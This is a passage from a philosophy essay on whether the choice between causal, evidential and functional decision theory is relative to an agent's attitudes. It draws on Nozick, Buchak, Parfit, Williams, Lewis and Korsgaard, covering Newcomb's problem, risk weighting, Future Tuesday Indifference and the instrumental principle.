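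The same question arises for Carla and Edith. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, whatever either of them does in any problem is consistent with CDT, EDT and FDT, so these are no longer the rival theories that relativism requires. If we may mention only what the two women care about, their outcomes are sums of money, which are the same for both. Either way, a preference for an act doesn't explain why Edith follows EDT and Carla follows CDT.

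### Giving weight to more than one theory

Nozick later proposed a different kind of difference. In his lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, which he reworked for his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he varied the amount in the transparent box. A strict follower of CDT should take both boxes even if the transparent one holds a single dollar. A strict follower of EDT should leave it behind even if it holds $900,000. Nozick thought that few people would be comfortable doing either. (He offers this as an observation about himself and his readers, without survey data.) He inferred that people give some weight to both theories, and he proposed that they choose the act with the greatest decision value:

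DV(A) = W_c × CEU(A) + W_e × EEU(A) + W_s × SU(A).

CEU(A) is the expected utility of act A under CDT, EEU(A) is its expected utility under EDT, and SU(A) is its symbolic utility. Each W is the weight the agent gives to the corresponding quantity.

An act's symbolic utility is the value it gets from what it stands for. A dieter who adopts the principle of never eating between meals makes each snack stand for all the others, so one biscuit carries the disvalue of a lifetime of snacking. A compulsive hand-washer may be symbolically washing away guilt. Nozick suggests that some people support anti-drug measures because the measures symbolise reducing drug use, and so keep supporting them despite strong evidence that they don't work.

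Symbolic utility is more complicated than Carla's fixed liking for one box. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal needn't have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, because it may not symbolise the goal at all. What an act symbolises can also depend on the alternatives. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can stand for being a cooperative person only because the agent could have done better for herself by defecting. For these reasons Nozick gives symbolic utility its own term in the formula instead of adding it to the value of each outcome.

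Symbolic utility may influence whether people take one box or two. Nozick suspects that two-boxers who are untroubled by missing the million attach great value, perhaps symbolic value, to being rational as they understand it. But symbolic utility can't explain the difference between Carla and Edith, who value only money, so we can leave the last term out for them.

That leaves the first two weights. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing, and under CDT it is worth $1,000 less. An agent who maximises decision value therefore takes one box when W_e × 979,000 is greater than W_c × 1,000, which requires the evidential weight to be more than 1/979 of the causal weight. If the transparent box holds X dollars instead of $1,000, the ratio W_e/W_c has to exceed X/(980,000 − X).

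| Amount in the transparent box | She takes one box if W_e/W_c is more than |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1/979,999 |
| $1,000 | 1/979 |
| $490,000 | 1 |
| $900,000 | 11.25 |

Someone who gives the theories equal weight switches to two boxes at $490,000. Someone who takes both boxes at $1,000 but only one at $1 gives EDT some weight, but no more than about a thousandth of what she gives CDT. So if Nozick is right about how weights work, ordinary two-boxers are very far from being evenly torn. (A supporter of FDT could add a fourth term, since Nozick allows for any plausible principle. FDT's figures match EDT's here, so its weight would count on the same side.)

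A simpler explanation of why people switch is that they doubt what they are told about causation. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, argue that the causal structure of Newcomb's problem is opaque. Nozick can stipulate that the choice has no influence on what the predictor did, but a contestant with a million dollars at stake may not quite believe him. Suppose that Carla follows CDT strictly but assigns probability ε to her choice influencing the prediction. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if it does and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't, so she takes one box when ε is greater than 1/980. This means the odds of influence against no influence must exceed 1/979, which is also the threshold for Nozick's weights. The two thresholds match for every other amount in the transparent box too. A strict follower of CDT with a small doubt about causation will therefore switch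 at the same point as someone who weighs both theories, so the switching is no evidence for weights. Some of the disagreement about the boxes may also be factual.

To separate the two explanations, we need a case without doubt about what causes what. Schmidtz and Wright imagine the contestant walking out with the unopened box under her arm when someone runs up and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. They think it uncontroversial that she should take it, and that seems right for Carla. But if the predictor also forecast the contestant's response to this offer, refusing the bill is still excellent evidence that she is carrying a million dollars, so Edith will refuse it. Carla and Edith therefore still differ when they agree about the causal facts.

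If that difference is a difference in weights, it is unclear what sort of attitude a weight is. It isn't a probability, because Carla and Edith agree about those. It isn't a desire for any outcome either, because it multiplies a whole expected utility, which already includes the desires. According to Nozick, anyone who asks whether supporters of CDT and EDT disagree about facts or about values is assuming that they share a single formula and can differ only over its probabilities or utilities. He answers that they can also disagree about the weights.

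This is close to what the relativist needs, but Nozick describes the weights in a way she can't accept. He says they measure the "legitimate force" of each theory, not the agent's uncertainty about which theory is correct. If a theory's force can be legitimate, it seems an agent can give it too much or too little weight, and there is a normative fact about how much it deserves. Nozick doesn't say what that fact would be, though he would welcome a theory that restricted the weights. He also suggests that the best weights may depend on the kinds of decision problem the world contains. That would make them relative to an agent's circumstances instead of her desires, so they would be the same for Carla and Edith, who live in the same world.

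Schmidtz and Wright sound more like relativists when they write that "our chosen principle is, after all, chosen." But they want knowledge of the causal structure to guide the choice, and Carla and Edith already agree about that structure. A relativist who borrows Nozick's formula has to drop the word "legitimate" and treat a weight as a fact about how far considerations of a certain kind move the agent. Carla's weights are then 1 for CDT and 0 for EDT, and Edith's are the reverse.

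### A precedent in attitudes to risk

The American philosopher Lara Buchak has argued, on grounds quite different from the relativist's, that decision theory already needs an attitude that is neither a belief nor a desire. If Buchak is right, a relativist who appeals to such an attitude isn't making it up to save her view. *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as the first, but he would rather be sure of having something. Expected utility theory has to treat them alike, because it implies that anyone who prefers the sure $50 values the second $50 less than the first. That is true of Alice but false of Bob.

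Expected utility theory also has trouble with people who are cautious about small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that, according to the theory, someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Many people would refuse the first bet, but almost nobody would refuse the second if the prize were large enough.

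Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble that yields a better outcome x₂ with probability p and a worse outcome x₁ otherwise, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The agent starts from the worst she can get and adds the possible gain, multiplied by r(p) instead of by its probability p. The risk function r represents how much a chance of doing better than the minimum counts for her. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25, not $50, to someone like Bob, who values money linearly. With more than two outcomes, the agent does the same for each step up from the minimum. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the weight of an outcome then depends on the chance of doing strictly better as well as on the outcome's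 own probability.

The theory can make sense of a well-known pattern of choices identified by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. We can get the second pair of options from the first by replacing an 89% chance of nothing with an 89% chance of $1 million in each option. Under expected utility theory, this adds the same amount to the value of each option, so it can't reverse anyone's preference. Now suppose that r(p) = p² and that $5 million is worth 2 to the agent and $1 million is worth 1. In the first pair, the options are worth 0.02 and 0.0121. In the second, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so she makes both of the usual choices.

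Buchak takes r to measure how the agent "structures the realization of his aims", and thinks this is neither a belief about how things will go nor a desire for more or less risk. Two people who value sums of money identically and agree about every probability still have to decide how far to give up a secure moderate sum for the chance of a large one, and their values and probabilities don't settle this. Buchak concludes that reason no more requires a single risk function than it requires a single set of desires. Reason does require that r run from 0 to 1 and never fall as p rises, so that a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse.

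One objection is that r is just part of an agent's utilities. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, presents r as a third internal attitude beside the two that expected utility theory recognises. Its sequel, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), accepts Buchak's account of which preferences are rational but denies that inner attitudes should combine as she describes. A defender of expected utility could handle Bob by splitting one of his outcomes. Suppose that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $50 is worth −50 to him. The coin-flip is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, the same as before but without r, which has been absorbed into the utilities as Carla's liking for one box was.

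Bob can reply that this misdescribes him. He might not mind having lost a gamble. He cares about the guaranteed minimum, which belongs to the gamble as a whole and not to any one of its outcomes. If his critics may redescribe his outcomes even where he sees no difference between them, they also lose their means of criticising the buyer with her three cars. Buchak rejects redescription too, although in *Risk and Tradeoffs* she sets out her alternative without arguing the point.

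A second objection is more serious for the relativist's use of the theory. Defenders of expected utility can agree that beliefs and desires leave r open and still hold that reason requires r(p) = p. The fact that most people choose as Allais described doesn't refute them. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, that such a mismatch between theory and practice may be normatively irrelevant. Buchak's case rests mainly on the claim that nothing in an agent's values or probabilities settles how she should trade security against opportunity. The relativist similarly argues that because the facts and the agent's desires leave the choice of decision theory open, reason does too. Someone who doubts that inference will doubt it in both cases. So Buchak gives the relativist a well-developed example of the kind of attitude she needs, but no independent reason to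 think that agents are free to have whichever attitude of that kind they like.

The risk function also differs from a supposition rule in what it does. It applies to probabilities that the agent already has, whereas a supposition rule determines which probabilities she uses. Suppose that Carla and Edith both adopt r(p) = p². Edith now values one box at 0.9801 × $1,000,000 = $980,100 and both boxes at $1,000 + 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $1,100, so she still takes one. For Carla, one box is worth q² × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more than that, so she still takes both. They have become equally cautious and disagree as much as ever. (If Edith were so cautious that she looked only at the worst possible outcome, she would take both boxes, since that guarantees her $1,000. But she would be doing it for the sake of the guarantee, which is not CDT's reason.)

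Bob can also explain his caution to someone bolder. By giving up the chance of $100, he gets a guaranteed $50, and the bolder person can see that the guarantee is a benefit, even if he wouldn't give up the chance for it. Edith has no such explanation to offer Carla. If Carla asks what Edith gets by taking one box, Edith will answer that she almost certainly gets a million dollars. Carla will reply that the million was already there and that taking one box gained Edith nothing. Each uses her own supposition rule to judge what the other's choice achieves. Perhaps this is why people readily attribute differences about risk to temperament, while two-boxers tend to think that one-boxers are confused.

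### An attitude towards how to pursue an end

The relativist should therefore say that Carla and Edith want the same thing and differ in what each counts as a way of pursuing it. Carla is disposed to choose acts based on what they would cause, and Edith based on what they would indicate. A follower of FDT would choose based on what depends on the output of her decision procedure. Each of these dispositions is closer to a plan, or to accepting a norm, than to a desire.

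This attitude governs how Carla and Edith pursue the goals they already have. It doesn't set a goal itself, so it isn't a desire, and step 4 needs rewording. The relativist can say instead that an agent chooses on the basis of her desires and an attitude of this kind, and that reason doesn't require one such attitude over another. This position is less Humean than the original, since Hume's merchant needed only a passion and some information about causes.

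The explanation may also be empty. If we can say only that Edith follows EDT because she is disposed to act on what her acts indicate, we have hardly said more than that she follows EDT. The attitude explains something only if it accounts for a range of her choices, including what she does when the predictor tosses a coin or when the transparent box holds $900,000. Those choices distinguished her from Carla with a taste for single boxes.

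## Hume's scratched finger and Parfit's Tuesdays: can a desire be irrational?

Carla and Edith differ in what they count as pursuing an end. The relativist holds that reason requires neither attitude, just as it requires no particular desires. If she is wrong about desires, and some are irrational even though they rest on no factual error, then Carla's attitude or Edith's might be irrational too.

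Hume gives three examples of preferences that are not contrary to reason. Someone might prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or prefer what he admits is a lesser good for himself to a greater one. The last example means that, for Hume, reason doesn't even require prudence.

Hume also explains why we are tempted to call such people irrational. Some desires, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are usually so calm that we mistake them for reason. Someone who would let the world end to avoid a scratch on his finger lacks desires that nearly everyone has, and we wrongly call this a failure of reasoning.

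In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith puts Hume's view in modern terms. A desire for a means includes a belief that the means will lead to some end, and we can have reasons for that belief. A desire for something for its own sake includes no belief, so it contains nothing for a reason to support.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that any act could be rational if we combine Hume's claim about desires with the view that people act rationally when they do what they expect will best satisfy their current desires. He prefers a view on which reason rules out some desires and may require others. On this view, which is still fairly permissive, someone can rationally choose a painful death to save several strangers, or want above all to compose a masterpiece, but wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else may be irrational.

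Parfit's best-known example of an irrational attitude is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain, so he commits neither of the faults that Hume recognised.

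In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this imaginary man with real people who postpone an ordeal although they know waiting will make it worse. Postponing a pain doesn't make it less painful or less theirs, so Parfit thought the delay gave them no reason to prefer the later pain. The same is true of moving a pain to a Tuesday.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used future pain to argue against subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting depend on our present desires. His Agony Argument, which Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, quotes from a draft, runs roughly as follows:

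1. I know that some future event would cause me agony.
2. Even after ideal deliberation, I have no desire now to avoid it.
3. If subjectivism is true, I therefore have no reason now to avoid it.
4. But everyone has a reason to avoid their own future agony.
5. So subjectivism is false.

The argument has to be about future agony, because anyone in agony now wants it to stop. Parfit thinks that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but that no sensation is bad in itself. People can't dislike a sensation before they have it, so they may have no present desire to avoid future agony. They will want it to stop later, but the subjectivists Parfit has in mind count only present desires.

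A relativist can reject step 4 by saying that future agony gives most people a reason, relative to what they care about, but gives the man in step 2 none. This position is consistent, but many people will find step 4 more obvious than any argument for relativism.

Some philosophers have tried to keep step 4 without accepting Parfit's conclusion. Smith argued that the Tuesday man draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than other people's, so ideal deliberation would correct them. Parfit replied that caring about the day of an ordeal is arbitrary, and caring about how much it hurts is not, only because the pain gives us a reason to care and the day does not. Subjectivists deny that such reasons exist. Parfit's reply seems right, since "avoid pain except on Tuesdays" is a consistent aim, and calling it arbitrary assumes some view of which differences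 matter.

Sobel accepts step 4 and defends subjectivism with a principle about time: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. The Tuesday man will have a reason to escape his agony when it comes, so he has one today. The principle doesn't determine what is worth wanting in the first place. Like transitivity, it applies to people whatever they want. If Parfit insists that a view containing such a principle isn't subjectivism, Sobel would rather give up the name than the view. (He sets aside some difficult cases, such as someone who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people.)

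A relativist about rationality has to concede a lot to use this defence, because Sobel's principle binds the Tuesday man whatever his present desires, even if he doesn't care about his future. Sobel justifies the principle by saying that it serves a person's concerns, whatever they are. Supporters of CDT and EDT could each say the same about their own theory.

### Street's consistent eccentric

Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against normative facts impressed Garfinkel, took the Humean side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asks what Parfit's man would have to be like, and suggests that it is harder to call him irrational once we describe his psychology in detail and suppose that his attitudes are fully consistent.

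*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes two ways to fill in Parfit's case of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. He still feels the pain but isn't distressed by it, so it seems reasonable for him not to worry about it beforehand.

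The post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. He is responding to a change in what pain is like for him, which only happens to coincide with Tuesdays. To test the attitude itself, we need someone whose experiences are the same all week. The post therefore offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, where his captors will make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

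I think the objection succeeds against Indy, but it doesn't show that the remaining man has a desire that is wrong in itself. He will spend Tuesday desperate for the pain to stop, and perhaps he seems irrational because he is knowingly frustrating that future desire. A Humean can describe this as a conflict between the man's present and later desires, but it counts against his present choice only if his later desires matter now, as Sobel's principle says they do. The man who protects his finger need not have any such conflict, and he may be glad of his choice for as long as he lives.

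### Gin, petrol and sound deliberation

The English philosopher Bernard Williams worked out how far reason can correct desires while still starting from them. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If the man mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, his belief would explain why, but Williams holds that he only thinks he has a reason to drink it.

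Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to do it. These motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as ordinary wants. Williams called such reasons "internal" and doubted that there were any others. Sound deliberation includes more than correcting a false belief about a bottle. A person can also work out how to do two things he wants by doing them in the right order, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him. He can vividly imagine getting what he wants, and as a result lose that desire or form a new one. But if a young man hates everything about military life, and no sound deliberation from his other motivations would lead him to join the army, he has no reason to join, even if his family insists that he does.

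It is less clear why deliberation has to be *sound*. The man with the petrol might not care whether his beliefs are true. According to Sobel, Williams later answered that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed, which would make the requirement depend on desire again. Sobel rejects this justification. He holds that what counts as ideal deliberation doesn't depend on anyone's wants, and that an agent's verdict after such deliberation determines her reasons even if she doesn't care what it would be.

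Whoever is right about that, Williams's account doesn't settle what Carla and Edith should do. Both want money, and neither has false beliefs about their situation. His simplest example of deliberation is discovering that an act would be a convenient way to satisfy a desire, but Carla and Edith disagree about whether taking one box is a way to satisfy theirs.

### The coherent sadist

Many people's main objection to Humean views is moral. The expressivist philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, and his desires don't conflict with one another or with any he'll have later. The relativist can't say that Caligula has made a mistake.

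She can still call Caligula cruel and try to stop him. Williams thought we could say many harsh things about a brutal man without saying that he has a reason to behave better. Opposing Caligula requires only that we care about his victims. This does reduce the conflict to one set of desires against another, as some people will object. But proving that Caligula had overlooked a reason wouldn't protect anyone unless he cared about reasons of that kind.

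One could instead deny that such a person is possible. In *Moral Reason*, Julia Markovits argues that immoral action is inconsistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, calls her case exceptionally clear but tries to show where someone can resist it.

Schroeder accepts that Caligula's desires might be coherent and tries to find him a reason to behave morally anyway. He defends this approach at length in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), and his *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007) explains the main idea. Susan wants coffee, and she wants to discuss an idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather where there is coffee. There is coffee in the lounge. Each desire is enough to make the coffee a reason for her to go there, so she would keep that reason if she lost either one. If every possible desire supported a particular reason in this way, everyone would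 have that reason, whatever they wanted.

To make this plausible for moral reasons, Schroeder requires very little for an act to count as promoting a desire. A driver who wants to be home by six can take an ugly road that will get him there in time, a pretty road that certainly won't, or another pretty road that offers a 1% chance. That chance gives him some reason to prefer the last road to the other pretty one. If so little is enough, it isn't incredible that acting morally does something to promote nearly any desire, even Caligula's. Schroeder admits that showing this would take much more work.

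A 1% chance is hardly worth considering, though, and Caligula would need a strong reason not to torture people. Schroeder therefore denies that the weight of a reason is proportional to the strength of the desire and to how well the act promotes it. This also helps with the opposite problem, that the theory creates too many reasons. In his example, Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she has a reason to sharpen her axe. Schroeder accepts this, and even accepts that there is a reason to eat your car, since it contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, but he says that such reasons may be very poor ones. They sound absurd partly because, when told there is a reason to do something, we assume that it is a weighty one.

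So the plausibility of the theory depends heavily on where the weights come from. According to Schroeder, a reason is weightier if it *ought* to carry more weight in deliberation. That "ought" can't just depend on how strongly the agent wants something, or Lucille's passion for axe-murder could outweigh everything else. Schroeder may have a good account of weight, but a relativist can't use it unless she can make this "ought" relative too. His theory is Humean about where reasons come from, but it allows that agents with strong desires can be badly wrong about what to do.

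### Desire as belief

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggests that desires can be correct or incorrect much as beliefs can. A belief is correct if what the person believes is true, admiration is correct if its object is admirable, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. A reason for a desire is evidence that its object is desirable. Feeling dizzy, by contrast, can't be correct or incorrect. Hume classed passions with states like thirst, whereas Thomson classes desire with belief. Smith thinks hers is the most promising explanation of reasons for desires.

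David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), tested a simple mathematical version of the view that desires track beliefs about goodness. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The thesis says that, for every rational agent,

V(A) = P(A°),

where P is her probability and V(A) is how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis calculated V as EDT does, by supposing that she learns A.

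He proved that this thesis conflicts with the standard way of updating beliefs, which is to condition on what one learns. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe his later and simpler argument. Learning A doesn't change V(A), because V(A) already measures how good things would be if she learned A. If the thesis still holds after she learns A, then V(A) must also equal P(A° | A). So P(A°) must equal P(A° | A), which means that learning A can't change her confidence that A would be good. But ordinary evidence can easily make the two probabilities unequal.

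Suppose a woman has applied for a job. The job may be good or bad, and she may or may not get it. She gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Her probability that the job is good is therefore 1/2, and so is her desire to get it. A friend on the committee then tells her that if the job is bad, she will certainly get it. This rules out the case in which the job is bad and she doesn't get it, and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Her probability that the job is good rises to 2/3. But her desire to get it stays at 1/2, because if she learned that she had got it, she would still think it equally likely to be good or bad.

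She can escape the result by calculating her desire as CDT does, holding the quality of the job fixed and imagining that she gets the job in all three cases. It is good in two of them, so V is also 2/3, and the thesis holds again. Collins found this way out and defends it by distinguishing between updating, which people do when they receive information, and supposing, which they do when they merely entertain a possibility. Conditioning is the right method for updating but needn't be for supposing.

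Hájek and Pettit keep evidential value and let the meaning of "good" vary. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, then A° can be a different proposition after the friend's news, and its new probability can match V(A). They argue that several established ethical theories make "good" or "right" vary in this way. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because a proposition chosen to fit the agent's state of mind at each moment need not be a claim that anything is objectively good. His answer seems right for present purposes, since if goodness shifts with Caligula's state of mind, it may not help show that he desires the wrong things.

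One could also object that the proof applies only to ideal agents who update perfectly. Replacing the equation with a rough match between desire and belief won't help, because the gap between the two can be large, as Hájek and Pettit point out. But Lewis's theorem refutes only one precise way of tying desire to belief, so it doesn't vindicate Hume's remark about the finger. Parfit could give up that tie and still maintain that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

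### A taste or a mistake?

Carla's disposition to judge acts by what they cause isn't a mistake of any kind Hume recognised, because she knows the relevant facts and still has it. It isn't much like a taste either, because it governs how she pursues anything she wants. Ronnie loves dancing and can accept that Bradley doesn't, whereas Carla has arguments for her disposition that she expects Edith to take seriously.

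It is closer to the principles that Sobel and Schroeder need to get from desires to reasons. Sobel wants people to pursue their ends effectively over time, and Schroeder says they have reasons to promote their desires. The driver promotes his desire by taking a road that gives him a chance of being home by six. Does Edith promote her desire for money by taking one box? The chance of finding the million is 99% given that she takes one box, but taking it does nothing to put the million there. A Humean theory of reasons needs a view about which of these facts matters, and desires alone don't supply one.

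Carla's disposition could still be irrational in the way that the Tuesday man's indifference seems to be. He makes a distinction that nobody else can see the point of, and he acts against a desire he knows he will have. The first complaint doesn't apply to Carla, since even Edith can see why someone would care whether an act brings money about. Something like the second applies to both women. Carla would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor makes his forecast, and would pay to be released afterwards. Edith takes one box, but she knows in advance that if someone showed her the contents first, she would take both whatever she saw, because her choice would no longer be evidence about them. These conflicts are weaker signs of irrationality than the Tuesday man's, because they arise from changes in what the women can affect or what they know, while their desire for money stays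 the same. They also don't favour either theory over the other.

If Parfit is right about agony, step 1 of the relativist's argument is false, because people can discover by reflection that they have a reason that doesn't depend on what they want. It would then be less surprising if there were also a fact about whether to reason as Carla does. But his case for the reason to avoid agony depends on how hard that reason is to deny, whereas about half of the people who think about Newcomb's problem deny that Carla should take both boxes.

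## Refusing the means to one's own end: is instrumental rationality optional?

Nora has a toothache and wants it to stop. She knows it will stop only if a dentist pulls the tooth. Her dentist can see her this afternoon, she can afford the fee, she isn't frightened, and there is nothing she would rather do. But she stays on the sofa until the surgery closes at five. She hasn't forgotten about the dentist, and she wants the pain to stop the whole time.

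Most people would call Nora irrational, though her desire, unlike the Tuesday man's, is ordinary. She seems to break the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the necessary means to their ends or give up the ends. Step 4 of the relativist's argument says that an agent can choose a decision theory only on the basis of her desires. This step can seem to assume the instrumental principle, because a desire for money is no basis for choosing anything unless wanting something bears on what to do. But if the principle binds Nora whatever she wants, at least one norm of practical rationality doesn't depend on desires. Few philosophers are willing to drop the principle. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that it is unusual to accept that reason requires coherence but deny that it requires this kind.

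### Hampton's unconditional norm

The American philosopher Jean Hampton used the instrumental principle against people who reject moral commands as too strange for a scientific picture of the world. "If you want your toothache to stop, you ought to see a dentist" is conditional, so Nora could escape it by ceasing to mind the pain. But the principle behind it would still apply to her if she wanted money or revenge instead, and she can't escape it by not caring about it. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton concluded that the principle has the same unconditional authority that moral commands are supposed to have. Anyone who thinks science leaves no room for such authority must therefore give up the instrumental principle along with morality.

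This doesn't prove that any moral command is binding. Someone could accept the instrumental principle because it is so hard to deny, and require equally good grounds for accepting any other norm. But she could no longer object to a norm such as "take both boxes" merely by saying that no norm could bind people regardless of what they want. A relativist who relies on that objection must reject the instrumental principle or explain its appeal in some other way.

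### Carroll's Tortoise

Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2023), a defence of Hume drafted two decades earlier, rejects the suggestion that everyone simply has a further desire to take the means to their ends, which evolution might explain. Any such desire would be contingent, whereas the requirement to take the means to one's ends is supposed to hold for everyone. In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), James Dreier used a dialogue by Lewis Carroll to give another reason why the suggestion fails.

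In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C as another premise but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on indefinitely. The Tortoise never draws the conclusion, however many premises he accepts, because he lacks the disposition to infer anything from them.

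Dreier argues that desires can't replace the instrumental principle, just as premises can't replace a rule of inference. Suppose we give Nora a desire to take the means to her ends. She knows that seeing the dentist would help satisfy this desire too. But she was already failing to do what would satisfy her desires, so she can ignore the new one as she ignored the old. We can often explain why a norm matters to someone by pointing to a desire that following it would serve, but this can't explain the instrumental principle, because the explanation works only for someone who already takes the means to her ends. Dreier, who was otherwise sympathetic to Hume, concluded that the principle has a special status, since without it a person couldn't have any reasons based on her desires.

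The argument shows that a desire can't do this job, but it raises a similar problem for appeals to a command of reason. If we convince Nora that reason commands her to see the dentist, we only add another belief to her notebook. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), makes a related objection to rationalists, that they can't explain how the principle motivates anyone. Nora lacks a disposition to act on her ends, and the regress doesn't show that reason requires her to have it.

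The Tortoise also helps explain why a desire couldn't account for the difference between Carla and Edith. Suppose Carla came to want, above all, to do what EDT recommends. She would take one box, but only because doing so would bring it about that she had followed EDT, so she would still be choosing acts for what they cause.

### Can anyone break the principle?

Korsgaard argues that Hume's followers can't explain how the instrumental principle guides us, because a norm can guide someone only if she could fail to follow it. Suppose Nora's end is just whatever she is most moved to pursue. If she stays on the sofa this afternoon, then staying there is her end, and she is taking the means to it. On this view, nobody could fail to take the means to her ends, so the principle couldn't guide anyone.

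To criticise Nora, we have to say that relief is still her end although she isn't pursuing it. Korsgaard thinks that having an end in this sense involves a commitment to it that goes beyond wanting it, and concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". She argues that unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any end. If she is right, the relativist is wrong about ends as well as means.

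The conclusion seems too strong. A woman might resolve to walk down every street in her town. If she then sits at home, still resolved to do it and knowing that she never will unless she gets up, she is open to the same criticism as Nora. Her resolution commits her even though no norm requires her to have that end. A Kantian could reply that a resolution she may drop whenever she likes doesn't bind her to anything, but the instrumental principle allows her to drop it and only forbids her to keep the end while refusing the means.

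Finlay agrees with Korsgaard that a norm must be possible to break, and uses this against her. He adds that a requirement of pure reason must be impossible to challenge intelligibly, and looks for a version of the instrumental principle that passes both tests. "Take the means to your ends" is too demanding. A man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring may find that he can get one only by stealing it, and rationality surely doesn't require him to steal. So the principle must let people give up their ends. It also can't apply to everything they desire. Someone who values world peace may believe that only killing half the world's population would achieve it. He shouldn't do that, but he needn't stop valuing peace either. The principle therefore has to concern what people intend. If Nora intends to end her pain and believes that seeing the dentist is necessary for this, she should intend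 to see the dentist or stop intending to end the pain.

Finlay accepts that nobody could reasonably object to this version, but he thinks nobody could break it. On his account, intending an end means intending to act so as to bring it about, which already includes intending whatever is necessary. One difficulty is that people don't intend everything they knowingly do. A man who turns on the light to avoid treading on his kitten may know that this will startle the fish, without intending to startle it. But he believes he can see the kitten only by turning on the light, so any effort he makes to see the kitten is directed at turning on the light. Finlay argues that as long as the man believes this, he can't intend to see the kitten without intending to turn on the light.

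If so, my description of Nora was misleading, because she wishes the pain would stop but doesn't intend to stop it. Finlay treats Korsgaard's example similarly. A woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller-coasters walks away in terror when her turn comes, and at that moment she no longer seems resolved to ride. A smoker who means to quit can have one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow. But if he has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, he abandons that resolution by lighting up.

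Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, objected that failing to pursue the means shows that someone has no end only if she also feels no inner conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay answers that people can feel all of these about things they merely wanted. That is a fair reply, but he has more trouble explaining intentions that slip someone's mind. A man who intends to buy milk on his way home gets angry about the traffic and drives straight past the shop. We would ordinarily say that he intended to buy the milk all along. Finlay suggests that the man's failure may be one of memory, or that he didn't really intend to buy milk when he passed the shop. The second suggestion protects the theory, but it gives an odd account of what people intend.

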